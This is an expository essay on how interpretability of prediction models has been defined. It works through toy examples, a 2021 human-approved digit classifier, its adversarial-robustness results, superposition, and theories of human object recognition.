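# Human-interpretable intermediate steps in prediction models, and how interpretability is defined

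## What interpretability has been taken to mean

A prediction model is a function that turns an input, such as a patient record or a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a label. People write some of these functions by hand, but most come from training, in which a procedure adjusts the model's numbers, called parameters, until its outputs for many example inputs come close to the correct ones. The values a model computes between input and output are its intermediate steps. An intermediate step might be the result of one rule in a hand-written checklist, or the activation of a single unit, which is a number, in a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units.

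Interpretability researchers study how well people can understand prediction models and whether the models' intermediate steps mean anything to a person. Ordinary software is easier to understand. Josh Batson, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, pointed out in an interview with Lawfare that an engineer wrote every line of a normal program, so anyone who wonders why it did something can step through the lines and find out. A trained model's intermediate steps develop during training, without anyone choosing or labeling them.

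Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what training rewards, usually accuracy on data, and everything that people who use the model want from it. An employer wants hiring decisions that are lawful and ethical as well as productive, and nobody knows how to write ethics down as a number to maximise. The later magazine version gives a simpler example: if basketballs are the only orange objects in the data, an image classifier can learn to label every orange object a basketball and still score well on images it has never seen.

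Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, retell a case with higher stakes. Researchers fitted a model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, and the model learned that asthma lowers the risk, when in fact it raises it. Patients with asthma had done well because they received aggressive treatment, but the data recorded only the outcome. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit first would have given these patients lower priority. More testing on the same kind of data would not have exposed the error, because the data contained the same pattern. The researchers caught it because they could read the model's asthma term on its own.

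*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) attributes the need for interpretability to incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of the problem leaves out something that matters. By the same reasoning, some systems, such as machines that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the systems work.

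### One model, three sets of steps

A very small model can illustrate where the definitions of interpretability differ. Suppose a clinic runs two tests, A and B, each positive (1) or negative (0), and a model outputs yes (1) when exactly one of them is positive. The model could compute this by subtracting "A and B" from "A or B", by subtracting B from A and squaring the result, or by looking up the answer in a table of the four possible cases.

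| A | B | A or B | A and B | (A or B) − (A and B) | A − B | (A − B)² | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The three methods give the same output in every row but use different steps. The or-and formula has two intermediate values with plain meanings, "at least one test is positive" and "both tests are positive". The squared formula has one intermediate value, which is zero when the tests agree and otherwise shows which test was positive. The lookup table's only intermediate step is finding the row.

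The difference matters once the inputs change. Suppose the laboratory starts reporting probabilities, and the two independent tests each come back at 0.5. The chance that exactly one is positive is then 0.5. The or-and formula, with "and" computed as the product and "or" as the sum minus the product, correctly gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The squared formula gives 0, and the lookup table has no row for this case. Someone who had checked only the four original outputs could not have predicted these results.

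### Transparency of the whole, the parts and the training

Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word, and he proposed some definitions. He called a model transparent if a person can understand how it works, and distinguished three levels at which that might hold.

Simulatability is transparency of the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed for the prediction. All three versions of the two-test model are simulatable.

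Decomposability is transparency of a model's parts, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The or-and formula clearly meets this definition. The squared formula does too, but it needs slightly more explanation, because squaring removes the sign so that the model treats both kinds of disagreement alike. The lookup table's parameters are its four entries, and the only explanation for each is "this is the answer here". The definition doesn't specify whether that counts as an intuitive explanation.

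Algorithmic transparency is about the training procedure. For a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. A formula written by hand has no training procedure to assess. But the or-and formula equals A + B − 2AB, and a standard least-squares fit with weights on A, B and the product AB will recover it exactly from clean data that contain all four cases. A small neural network trained on the same four cases can end up with different weights from different starting points, even when every version gives the right answers.

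Using these definitions, Lipton argued that sufficiently large linear models, unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees (chains of yes-no questions) can all be less transparent than a compact neural network. This contradicts the popular belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. For example, if the two-test model is extended to twenty tests, with yes still meaning that exactly one is positive, the lookup table has 1,048,576 rows, and the linear version, with a weight for each combination of tests, has 1,048,575 terms. A neural network can compute the same answer with only two hidden units, and a person can follow how it works in a minute. One unit switches on when at least one test is positive, the other switches on when at least two are, and the output is the first minus the second.

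The big table also has an ambiguity that Lipton noticed in decision trees. A tree can have an enormous number of nodes while the path through it for any single case stays short. Similarly, a person can quickly look up one patient in a table of a million rows but couldn't read through all of them. So simulatability may be two properties, one that depends on the size of the model and another that depends on how much work a single prediction takes.

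The post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* similarly distinguishes following a decision from knowing the theory behind a procedure. Its example is Monte Carlo tree search, which plays games by sampling many possible continuations and favouring moves that turn out well. A person who could simulate a strong tree search in reasonable time could play as well as the program, so strict simulatability would rule out every model that outperforms people. But people do understand tree search. The post therefore proposes "theory simulatability", which requires that a person who has studied the algorithm for a few hours can then run it on blank paper without notes, however long that takes. Memorising a matrix of weights would not be feasible. The rule "exactly one of the twenty is positive" passes this test and the million-row table, taken as a bare table, fails it, although the two always agree.

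Lipton was also wary of decomposability. It disqualifies models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered, and even a weight that looks intuitive can mislead. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to compete with neural networks on accuracy, and with such inputs they are no longer decomposable.

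Later papers do not use the three notions consistently. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests them, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's wording. If the two tests were labelled only x17 and x42, a clerk who did not know what they measured could still compute the squared formula but could not explain any of its inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" for an open mathematical path from input to output, whereas Lipton applied the term to the learning algorithm.

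### Definitions that start from the person

Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can be explained or presented "in understandable terms to a human". This is close to a dictionary definition (they cite Merriam-Webster), but they add substance by proposing three kinds of evaluation to test whether a system meets it.

In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task. The clinic would give its doctors one version of the two-test model and see whether they catch more errors with it. A human-grounded evaluation also uses people, often lay participants, but gives them a simpler task. In forward simulation, the experimenter shows someone the model and an input and asks for the output. In counterfactual simulation, the experimenter asks what would have to change to get a different output, such as what would turn the model's no into a yes when both tests are positive.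 A functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people, only a formal stand-in for understandability such as the length of the formula. This is easier to run, but Doshi-Velez and Kim regard it as most appropriate where experiments with people have already validated the stand-in. Their caution is reasonable, because counting operations would rate the squared formula (a subtraction and a squaring) as easier to understand than the or-and formula (an or, an and, a subtraction), and it is far from clear that patients or nurses would agree.

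*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports one attempt to turn Lipton's terms into survey questions. It found no set protocol for either simulatability or decomposability. For simulatability, the survey used multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and for decomposability, questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. For the two-test model, a decomposability question might be "If B is positive, what happens to the output when A goes from negative to positive?" The output changes from yes to no, and a person can know how to calculate each case without having noticed this change.

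Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from how people explain things to one another. Following Biran and Cotton, who surveyed explanation in machine learning, Miller counts a model as more interpretable the better an observer can understand what caused its decision. Biran and Cotton's own wording, which Beisbart and Räz (2022) quote in *Philosophy of science at sea*, is broader. It counts a system as interpretable if its "operations can be understood by a human", either by looking inside the system or through an explanation.

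Miller emphasizes causes, and when people ask for causes, they ask why one thing happened rather than another and expect one or two causes selected from many. A patient with two positive tests might ask why the answer was no rather than yes. With the or-and formula, one can reply that "both positive" was true and cancelled the yes. With the squared formula, the reply is that the difference was zero. With the lookup table, the reply is that the fourth row contains a no, which is true but would satisfy few people. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification. Justifying a decision means arguing that it was a good one, which is possible without explaining how it was made.

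Murdoch and colleagues define interpretable machine learning as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data. They judge an interpretation by predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the world), descriptive accuracy (how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned) and relevancy (whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into its problem). The statement "the model outputs yes when either test is positive" matches the two-test model in three of the four rows, so its descriptive accuracy is imperfect. The statement "the model outputs yes when the tests disagree" is right in all four, and it is more useful to a laboratory manager looking for faulty equipment than to a patient. Neither statement bears on predictive accuracy, which depends on whether disagreement between the tests has anything to do with disease.

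In this framework, simulatability is still one way to get high descriptive accuracy. The example is a list of seven if-then rules for the risk of stroke, learned from 12,586 patients, which a reader without technical training can apply from the top down. Murdoch and colleagues place modularity below simulatability. A model is modular if a person can interpret a meaningful portion of it independently. The pneumonia model was modular because its designers could plot the contribution of each input separately, without understanding the whole model at once, and one of the plots looked wrong.

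### Explanations after the fact

All the definitions so far allow for models that people understand by looking at them. Much of the field instead works on explaining models after training them. Lipton called this post-hoc interpretability, meaning information about a model's predictions that need not reveal how the model works. For example, a second program might write a sentence to go with each prediction. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that would most affect the output if they changed. Explanation by example points to similar past cases, much as doctors do.

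Explaining a model's predictions afterward avoids giving up accuracy for a simpler model, but the explanation can be plausible and wrong. For example, a program could print "the tests disagree" beside every yes from the two-test model. The message gives the value of an intermediate step if the model uses the squared formula, but if it uses the lookup table, the message is still true of the patient and corresponds to nothing the table computes. If the clinic tuned the program to keep patients happy, it might learn to print reassuring messages unrelated to the decision. Lipton compared this to admissions officers crediting "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that hid racial or gender discrimination.

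Such cases lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. The US standards institute NIST (2021) separates faithfulness from understandability in its four principles for explainable AI. One principle requires explanations that users can understand, and another requires explanations that correctly reflect the system's process. Rudin argues for replacing opaque models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining them.

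### Four questions the definitions answer differently

People who disagree about whether a model is interpretable often mean different things by the word. Definitions can differ in what must be understood, who must understand it, whether the model's output must depend on it, and whether a person must be able to follow how the steps combine.

| Definition | Unit | Who must understand | Must the output depend on it? | Must the steps combine in a way a person can follow? |
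|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | The whole model | A person with reasonable time | Yes, the person runs the model's own calculations | Yes |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | Each input, parameter and calculation | Left open | Not required | No |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Whatever someone presents or explains | A human, chosen to suit the task | Not in the definition | Only if the test is to predict outputs |
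| Miller | The cause of a decision | An observer | Yes | As far as the cause requires |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Relationships the model has learned | A stated audience | Through descriptive accuracy | Only for simulatable models |

The question of whether the output depends on a step is the easiest to overlook. For example, the squared formula can be extended to (A − B)² + 0 × (A and B). The added step, "both tests are positive", is clear, so anyone inspecting the parts one at a time would approve it, but it has no effect on the output. Changing a step's value by hand and watching the output can reveal this. In the extended formula, changing "A and B" leaves the output the same. In the or-and formula, changing "A and B" from 1 to 0 for a patient with two positive tests changes the output from no to yes, as expected from the step's meaning.

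Combination fails in a different way, because people can read each part of a model without understanding what the whole model does. This is true of the million rows in the twenty-test table and the terms of the long linear version. Both models do well on decomposability but badly on simulatability.

Doshi-Velez and Kim list a user's expertise and available time among the things that probably change what that user needs. A statistician sees at once why one would square a difference. A nurse at the bedside may have a few seconds and might well prefer the four-row table, whereas a scientist with a large data set can spend hours. A claim that a model is interpretable is incomplete unless it says who must understand it.

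### Human-like steps and understandable steps

A model can be understandable without working the way people do, and the reverse is also possible, so interpretability should not require resemblance to human thinking. *ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024) quotes a standard statistics textbook which suggests that the decision tree is popular with medical scientists "perhaps because it mimics the way that a doctor thinks". The textbook offers this resemblance as a reason for popularity, but it is easy to confuse resemblance with understandability.

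Murdoch and colleagues describe neural networks that researchers trained to predict how individual brain cells respond when macaque monkeys look at pictures. The cells lie in V4, an area partway through the visual system, so the networks' outputs imitate an intermediate stage of primate vision. The networks predict the responses accurately but give little insight into which patterns in a picture excite a cell. To find those patterns, the researchers searched for images that drive a model cell as hard as possible, using eighteen different models together so that the result would not depend on the quirks of one. The networks therefore resemble this stage of vision, at least in their responses, without making it understandable. Their accuracy also cannot show whether they produce those responses in the same way as the monkey's brain.

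People can understand a procedure that they do not or could not use themselves. Anyone with school algebra can understand the squared formula, but it is hard to believe that a clinician looks at two test results, subtracts one from the other and squares the difference. People also understand tree search, but they could not carry it out in their heads at the speed of a computer.

Output match is agreement between a model's answers and a person's, however they were reached, and step match is agreement between their intermediate steps. All three versions of the two-test model have a perfect output match with a clinician who follows the exactly-one rule, but their step match depends on how the clinician applies it. Thinking "at least one, but not both" is close to the or-and formula, thinking "do they disagree?" is closer to the squared formula, and consulting a chart on the wall is a table lookup.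 Researchers can't identify the clinician's steps just by asking, because, as Lipton remarked, the processes by which people decide and those by which they explain their decisions may be distinct, for all anyone knows. By Lipton's definitions, people are not transparent at all, and their explanations are post-hoc.

Cognitive scientists take their vocabulary for this from David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical machinery, whether neurons or silicon. The three versions of the two-test model are identical at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, and any of them could run on a chip or on paper. Matching outputs are evidence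 only about the computational level. Beisbart and Räz report that Zednik has used Marr's levels to sort out who needs which explanation. The builder of a model typically asks how it turns inputs into outputs, which calls for an algorithmic or implementational answer. A person affected by the decision is more likely to ask why, which Zednik treats as a question at the computational level.

### One property or several

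In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that much of the confusion over the term comes from conflating explanation with understanding. They hold that neural networks are already explainable by the standards philosophers apply to any scientific phenomenon. One of their examples is a network that classifies breast tissue in mammograms. Its classification of an image can be deduced from the image's input values, all the network's weights, and the law that the image is assigned to the most probable class. Nobody could understand an explanation this complex, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that it is still an explanation, because complexity only makes an explanation harder to understand.

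Interpretation then means turning an explanation into another that people understand better. The new explanation may cover all or part of the original, apply to all cases or to one, and preserve the original's structure or only approximate it. Turning the million-row table into "exactly one test is positive" would be an interpretation in this sense.

Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explainability and interpretability stipulative. If explanations of neural networks were so easy to come by, it would be strange that computer scientists work so hard to get them. Researchers who try to make a network interpretable want to understand the network, and they usually have no existing explanation to improve. Beisbart and Räz would rather treat explainability and interpretability as one topic with several aspects and analyse both in terms of understanding. Different people may care about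 different aspects, but they argue that whether someone has properly addressed a given aspect is a matter of fact.

On this last point they seem to be right, at least about intermediate steps. Erasmus and colleagues count a complete list of weights as an explanation, so on their account every step of every network is already part of an explanation, and the whole difficulty lies in defining "understandable". Defining it raises the questions of unit, audience, dependence and combination again. Their typology of interpretation is useful for describing methods, but it does not specify which of these requirements a step has to meet.

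Räz has since argued that there is more than one kind of understanding even among models that nearly everyone calls interpretable. People understand a linear model through the form of its equation, and can infer its behaviour everywhere from its behaviour at one point. They understand a small decision tree through the way it divides up the possible inputs, and knowing what happens in one region gives no information about the next. Räz denies that this variety makes interpretability ill-defined, as Lipton had suggested, or that researchers should stop pursuing it as a goal in its own right, as Krishnan has proposed. Räz's reason is that mathematical proofs also use many different methods, yet mathematicians can still check whether a given proof is good.

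Researchers are still proposing unified definitions, including a mathematical one that matches a model's steps to a person's and others that rely on symmetry. Räz's analysis suggests that any yes-or-no definition will be difficult to justify. A model becomes harder to understand as it gets larger, as it takes more inputs, as the curves for single inputs get more complicated, and as more inputs interact. Because a model can improve on one of these while getting worse on another, a yes-or-no definition would have to combine all four into a single scale and draw a principled line on it.

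## A digit classifier whose every feature a person approves

In 2021 two researchers proposed a mathematical definition that classifies a model as either interpretable or not. They call a prediction model "completely human-interpretable" if each of its steps matches a step a person takes to reach the same answer. They then trained small classifiers of handwritten digits, with a user approving the features one by one. This approach is the most literal version of the idea that every intermediate step should make sense to people, and digits are simple enough to show how well it works.

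### Matching the model's steps to a person's

The definition compares two systems that process the same input x. The model turns x into a series of intermediate values x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and an output f(x). The person's recognition system turns x into values z₁, z₂, …, zₘ and an output h(x).

The first part concerns only the outputs, and says the person understands the model on input x if dist(f(x), h(x)) < δ, where dist measures the distance between two values and δ is a tolerance. The second part also requires the person's values to include a sequence, in the same order as the model's steps, such that each xᵢ lies within δ of its counterpart. The third part requires the match to hold on more than a share u of the samples.

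In this invented example, a model recognises the digit 7 by scoring the top bar, then the slanted stroke, then the whole digit. The table gives the distance between the model's value and a person's for ten images, with δ = 0.1.

| Image | Bar | Slant | Output | All within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | yes |
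| 4 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | yes |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.04 | no |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | yes |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.30 | no |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.02 | no |
| 9 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 | yes |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.02 | yes |

The whole sequence matches on seven images out of ten, a share of 0.7, so the model is completely human-interpretable if u is 0.6 but not if u is 0.8. If only the outputs counted, the share would be 0.9.

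The definition is asymmetric, because the person may have steps that the model lacks, but a model fails if it has a step that no person takes. For example, someone looking at a 7 may also notice the thickness of the pen, and the model needs no matching step. The asymmetry makes sense if the aim is for people to follow the model, though it favours models with few visible steps. A model that shows no intermediate steps only has to match the outputs, so a table of stored answers would pass.

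Treating matching outputs as understanding is hard to defend, because the three versions of the two-test model also had matching outputs. By this standard, anyone who reads digits correctly would already understand an ordinary digit classifier on about 98% of test images.

Matching the intermediate values is a stricter test, but it doesn't show that the two systems perform the same operations. If both get 4 from 2 and 2, one may have added and the other multiplied, and the definition doesn't require anyone to look for a sample that would tell them apart.

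### A user in place of the human process

The researchers admit that nobody can apply the definition directly. People may have infinitely many recognition processes, some of them unconscious, and nobody can write them all down, so there is no list of z values to compare with the model's. Instead, the researchers ask a user whether the feature each neuron has learned is meaningful.

In these networks a neuron is a small filter that slides across the image and produces a map of where it responds. Training works through the network one layer at a time. It adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong answers: a sparsity penalty, which favours solutions where most numbers are zero, and a correlation penalty, which discourages neurons from duplicating one another. For each layer, the user looks at the neurons' maps for some sample images and picks out the meaningful neurons. The program freezes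 those and retrains the others, and the user looks again.

An extension saves some of this labour. When the user approves a feature, the program trains a separate detector to reproduce it and stores the detector in a pool. If a stored detector's output is within δ of a new neuron's output on more than a share u of the samples, the program approves the neuron automatically. It compares two machine outputs and relies on the person's approval of the earlier feature. This is the only place where the procedure calculates δ and u.

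The procedure also checks less than the definition requires, because it tests each feature separately. In the table above, the bar, the slant and the output each match on nine images out of ten. With u set at 0.8, each would pass on its own, although the whole sequence matches on only seven. The gap grows with the number of features. When thirty features each match on 97% of images, all thirty match on about 40% if their failures are independent, and possibly on as few as 10% if they are not.

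The user also does not review how the features combine. The larger of the two digit networks has ten neurons in its first layer and twenty in its second, with 5,000 weights between the two layers. The user approves all thirty neurons without looking at any of these weights. In Lipton's terms, this approval partially checks decomposability and provides little evidence of simulatability.

### Whether another user would agree

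The experiments do not measure whether different users approve the same neurons, though other studies suggest that this matters. In a test in *Network Dissection* (2017), raters looked at image patches that strongly activated each unit of a network trained to recognise places. They accepted an interpretation for 57 of the 96 units in the first layer and 194 of the 256 in the fifth. A second group then judged the accepted descriptions and found 82% of them accurate in the first layer, 76% in the second and 91% in the fifth. People agreed most about objects and parts, and less about the shapes and textures in earlier layers. A digit classifier's strokes are closer to those shapes and textures. If a second user confirmed 80% of the thirty features in the larger digit network, six of them would lose their approval.

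People's confidence in their description of a feature is a poor measure of whether others would agree with it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 377 people about features of six image models. Some participants described a feature in their own words and rated how sure they were. Others saw examples of a feature and clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, but its features came last both in the clicking task and in how well different people's descriptions agreed.

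The choice of example images matters too. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that units people interpreted well in an easy task were not always interpretable in harder ones. Colin and colleagues also found that a common test overstates how well people understand units. In that test, people see some images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information, participants still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could do this by working out what the unit did not respond to.

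"Is this feature meaningful?" is an easier test to pass than any of these, since a user can say yes without predicting anything. The training loop makes this worse because it retrains whatever the user rejects, which selects for features that look meaningful on the images shown, whether or not they behave the same way on others. Asking users to predict the feature's response to new images, as in the clicking task, would be an easy improvement.

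### Colours, lines and corners

The experiments used two data sets. MNIST is a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. To make CMNIST, the researchers coloured the digits 1, 4 and 7 red, green or blue, which gives nine categories such as "blue 1". They assumed that a person would need five patterns to tell the nine categories apart: the three colours, horizontal lines and vertical lines.

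The network for coloured digits has a single intermediate layer of five neurons. After training, each neuron matched one of the five patterns. Given a blue 1, the network detects blue and a vertical stroke, which contribute most to its answer. This is about as clear as a neural network's reasoning gets, but the case is favourable because the researchers had chosen both the patterns and the number of neurons.

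Plain digits have no such list. The researchers reused the features saved from the coloured digits and trained two intermediate layers. Neurons in the first layer responded to lines at particular angles, such as horizontal or tilted by 45 degrees. Neurons in the second responded to lines and to more complex shapes, including a corner that occurs in 2, 4 and 5 and a rounded shape that occurs in 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network recognised one 2 from a corner at the bottom left, a horizontal line at the bottom and a tilted line in the middle. A person might plausibly describe a 2 in the same way. The published pictures show only some of the neurons, so we can't tell from them whether all thirty are this clear.

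Whether people really recognise digits from such strokes is a separate question, which experiments on human vision address better than a user's approval does.

### Accuracy under attack

The researchers also argued that an interpretable model should be less vulnerable to adversarial images, which are images altered so slightly that a person still classifies them correctly but a model does not. They argued that such changes rarely fool people because people rely on the direction and position of strokes, which small changes to a few pixels hardly affect. A model that used the same features should also resist them. On this view, vulnerability comes partly from too little data or poor training and partly from the model working differently from a person, and interpretability would reduce the second part.

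They tested this with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes an image's pixels to increase the model's error while keeping the changes within a limit. This limit, the perturbation size, is usually the most any pixel may change on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They compared the approved network with two others of the same structure, an ordinary one (the baseline) and one trained with the sparsity penalty but no user. The table shows the share of images each network classified correctly.

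| Digits | Network | No attack | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Baseline | 0.984 | 0.712 | 0.265 | 0.037 |
| Plain | Sparse | 0.984 | 0.777 | 0.355 | 0.051 |
| Plain | Approved | 0.984 | 0.791 | 0.392 | 0.061 |
| Coloured | Baseline | 0.985 | 0.088 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| Coloured | Sparse | 0.985 | 0.190 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Coloured | Approved | 0.986 | 0.321 | 0.037 | 0.022 |

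Approval did not reduce accuracy on clean images, and the approved network did best in nearly every column. But most of the benefit on plain digits came from sparsity. At a perturbation of 0.2, sparsity alone raised accuracy by 0.090, and the approved network added another 0.037. Under a second attack method at the same perturbation size, sparsity alone raised accuracy on plain digits from 0.658 to 0.765, and the approved network reached 0.785. The approved network's additional gain may not be due to the user, because that network also had the correlation penalty and the sparse one did not. The results are single figures with no spread over repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how much differences of this size would vary.

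The results on coloured digits support the claim less well. At 0.1 the approved network had a clear advantage, and more of it came from the last step than from sparsity. But at 0.2 all three networks were right on less than 4% of images, when guessing among nine categories would give 11%. Every neuron in the approved network for coloured digits matched a named pattern, so if readable features gave protection, it should have been more resistant than the network for plain digits, but it was far more fragile. The two networks differ in depth and task, so the comparison isn't clean, but it doesn't suggest that readability gave much protection.

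Even the best accuracy, 0.392, is far below that of networks trained to resist attacks, though attack settings differ between experiments. In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, kept accuracy on plain digits above 90% under PGD.

Networks can also get that resistance from features that look nothing like strokes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that adversarially trained digit networks used only three of the 32 filters in their first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. In effect, the first layer made three copies of the image, each with the pixels below some brightness erased. Small changes to a dark pixel then have no effect, because the pixel stays below the threshold. A person could easily understand this method but wouldn't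 describe it as how people read digits.

Thresholds like these may also make a network look more resistant than it is. PGD relies on gradients to find which direction increases the error, and a threshold can hide that information without removing the weakness, which is called gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that sparse filters of this kind are often, but not consistently, associated with weakness against attacks that do not use gradients. The approved networks were tested only with gradient-based attacks, so some of the advantage from sparsity could be due to gradient masking.

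### Do readable features protect a model?

The argument from strokes fails to distinguish a stroke on the page from the number that represents it in the network. For example, a hypothetical filter could detect horizontal lines in a patch of five by five pixels by adding up the brightness of the middle row and subtracting a quarter of the brightness of each pixel outside that row. If white is 1 and black is 0, a white line along the middle row scores 5 and one down the middle column scores 0, so any user would approve the filter.

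An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.2 can lower the horizontal line's score from 5 to 3 by dimming the line and lightening its surroundings. The attacker can also raise the vertical line's score from 0 to 1 by dimming that line and lightening the rest of the middle row. The difference between the two scores then falls from 5 to 2. With changes of up to 0.3 it falls to 0.5, and a person can still easily tell the two lines apart. So a feature can have a clear meaning on clean images, which are all the user saw, and still be unreliable on attacked ones.

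Some better evidence supports the link. Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, studied models that predict the emotions in film music. One was a concept bottleneck model, which first predicted seven named concepts, such as melodiousness and dissonance, and then computed the emotions from them. A control model had the same structure but was not trained on the seven concepts. Under attack, the concept model's errors grew much less than the control's, and about as little as those of adversarially trained models.

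This comparison rules out the network's structure as the explanation, but not the data. The concept model learned its seven qualities from 5,000 song excerpts, while the control used only the training portion of 360. The digit researchers list too little data as one cause of vulnerability. A fairer control would learn seven unhelpful labels from the same 5,000 excerpts. Hoedt and colleagues also note that they tested only one model and one task. Models designed to be interpretable can still be vulnerable, and *Birds look like cars* (2025) discusses successful attacks on several kinds of them, for both images and text.

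Superposition is a rival explanation of vulnerability that doesn't depend on the network being unlike a person. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, so turning up one feature slightly turns up the others. Suppose ten features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2. If an attacker raises each of them by 0.5, the target rises by 1, although no single change was large.

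Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small synthetic networks where they knew what every feature meant. They calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps between features, and the attacks that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical). Knowing what the features meant did not protect the network while they overlapped. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary, so the two explanations could both be partly right.

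Superposition may also explain why interpretability and resistance so often appear together. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduced superposition in toy models. With less overlap, a neuron can stand for one thing, which makes it easier to read. Resistance and readable neurons would then share a cause, and making neurons readable in another way, such as by asking a user, need not make the model resistant. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reviewing the evidence in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider it unresolved how far this applies to large networks, where different indirect measures give conflicting results. The association also depends on the kind of data. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training often makes image features easier for people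 to interpret, but the same is not true of other kinds of data.

Looking at the images that fool a model is a better test of whether it uses features like a person's than measuring how often it fails. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) examined the images that fooled their own digit classifier. Most had changed towards the point where a person would also begin to see the other digit. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether the approved networks would pass such a test.

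### A later version of the definition

The closest later work is *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), which gives a similar definition without citing the earlier one. It defines a model as interpretable to a user if two procedures always give the same answer. In the first, the model computes its answer and someone translates that answer into the user's terms. In the second, someone translates the input into the user's terms and the user works out the answer.

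The translation improves on the 2021 definition, which measures the distance between a neuron's activation and a value in someone's mind as if both were on the same scale. Barbiero and colleagues make the translation an explicit part of the definition and give conditions for when it is sound. They also treat interpretability as a matter of degree. If the two routes agree on only some inputs, the model is partially interpretable. This serves much the same purpose as u but doesn't require a cutoff.

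They also state more clearly that agreement on the images someone has checked guarantees nothing about the rest. Checking every possible image is infeasible, since even a grid of ten by ten black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. They check the concepts instead. If the answer depends only on five yes-or-no concepts, such as the three colours and two line directions, there are just 32 combinations to check. This works only if nothing else about the image affects the answer and each concept is correct for every image. Attacks on the coloured digits show how easily the second condition can fail.

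The basic form of the newer definition has the same weakness as the old one, in that it only requires final answers to agree. A second form also requires the concepts to match, but even then the labels can be wrong. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model that swaps the concepts "zero" and "one" and still correctly reports whether a number is even. They contrast their approach with causal abstraction, a stricter framework that also requires two systems to respond the same way to interventions. For the coloured digits, that would mean switching off the "blue" neuron and turning on the "red" one by hand, then checking that the answer changes from "blue 1" to "red 1".

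## Image classifiers compared with human vision

Under the 2021 definition, an interpretable model must match the steps a person takes. The definition can apply to image classifiers only if human perception has such steps. Vision scientists have proposed some but disagree about what the steps are.

### From edges to objects

Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people recognise most objects from about 36 simple solids, called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. On this theory, vision first extracts the edges in an image, which gives something like a line drawing. It then detects properties of the edges that usually stay the same when the viewpoint changes, such as whether they are curved, parallel or symmetrical, line up with one another, or end at the same point. It also divides the object into parts at the points where the outline turns sharply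 inward. It uses the edge properties to identify which geon each part is, then compares the arrangement of geons with arrangements in memory.

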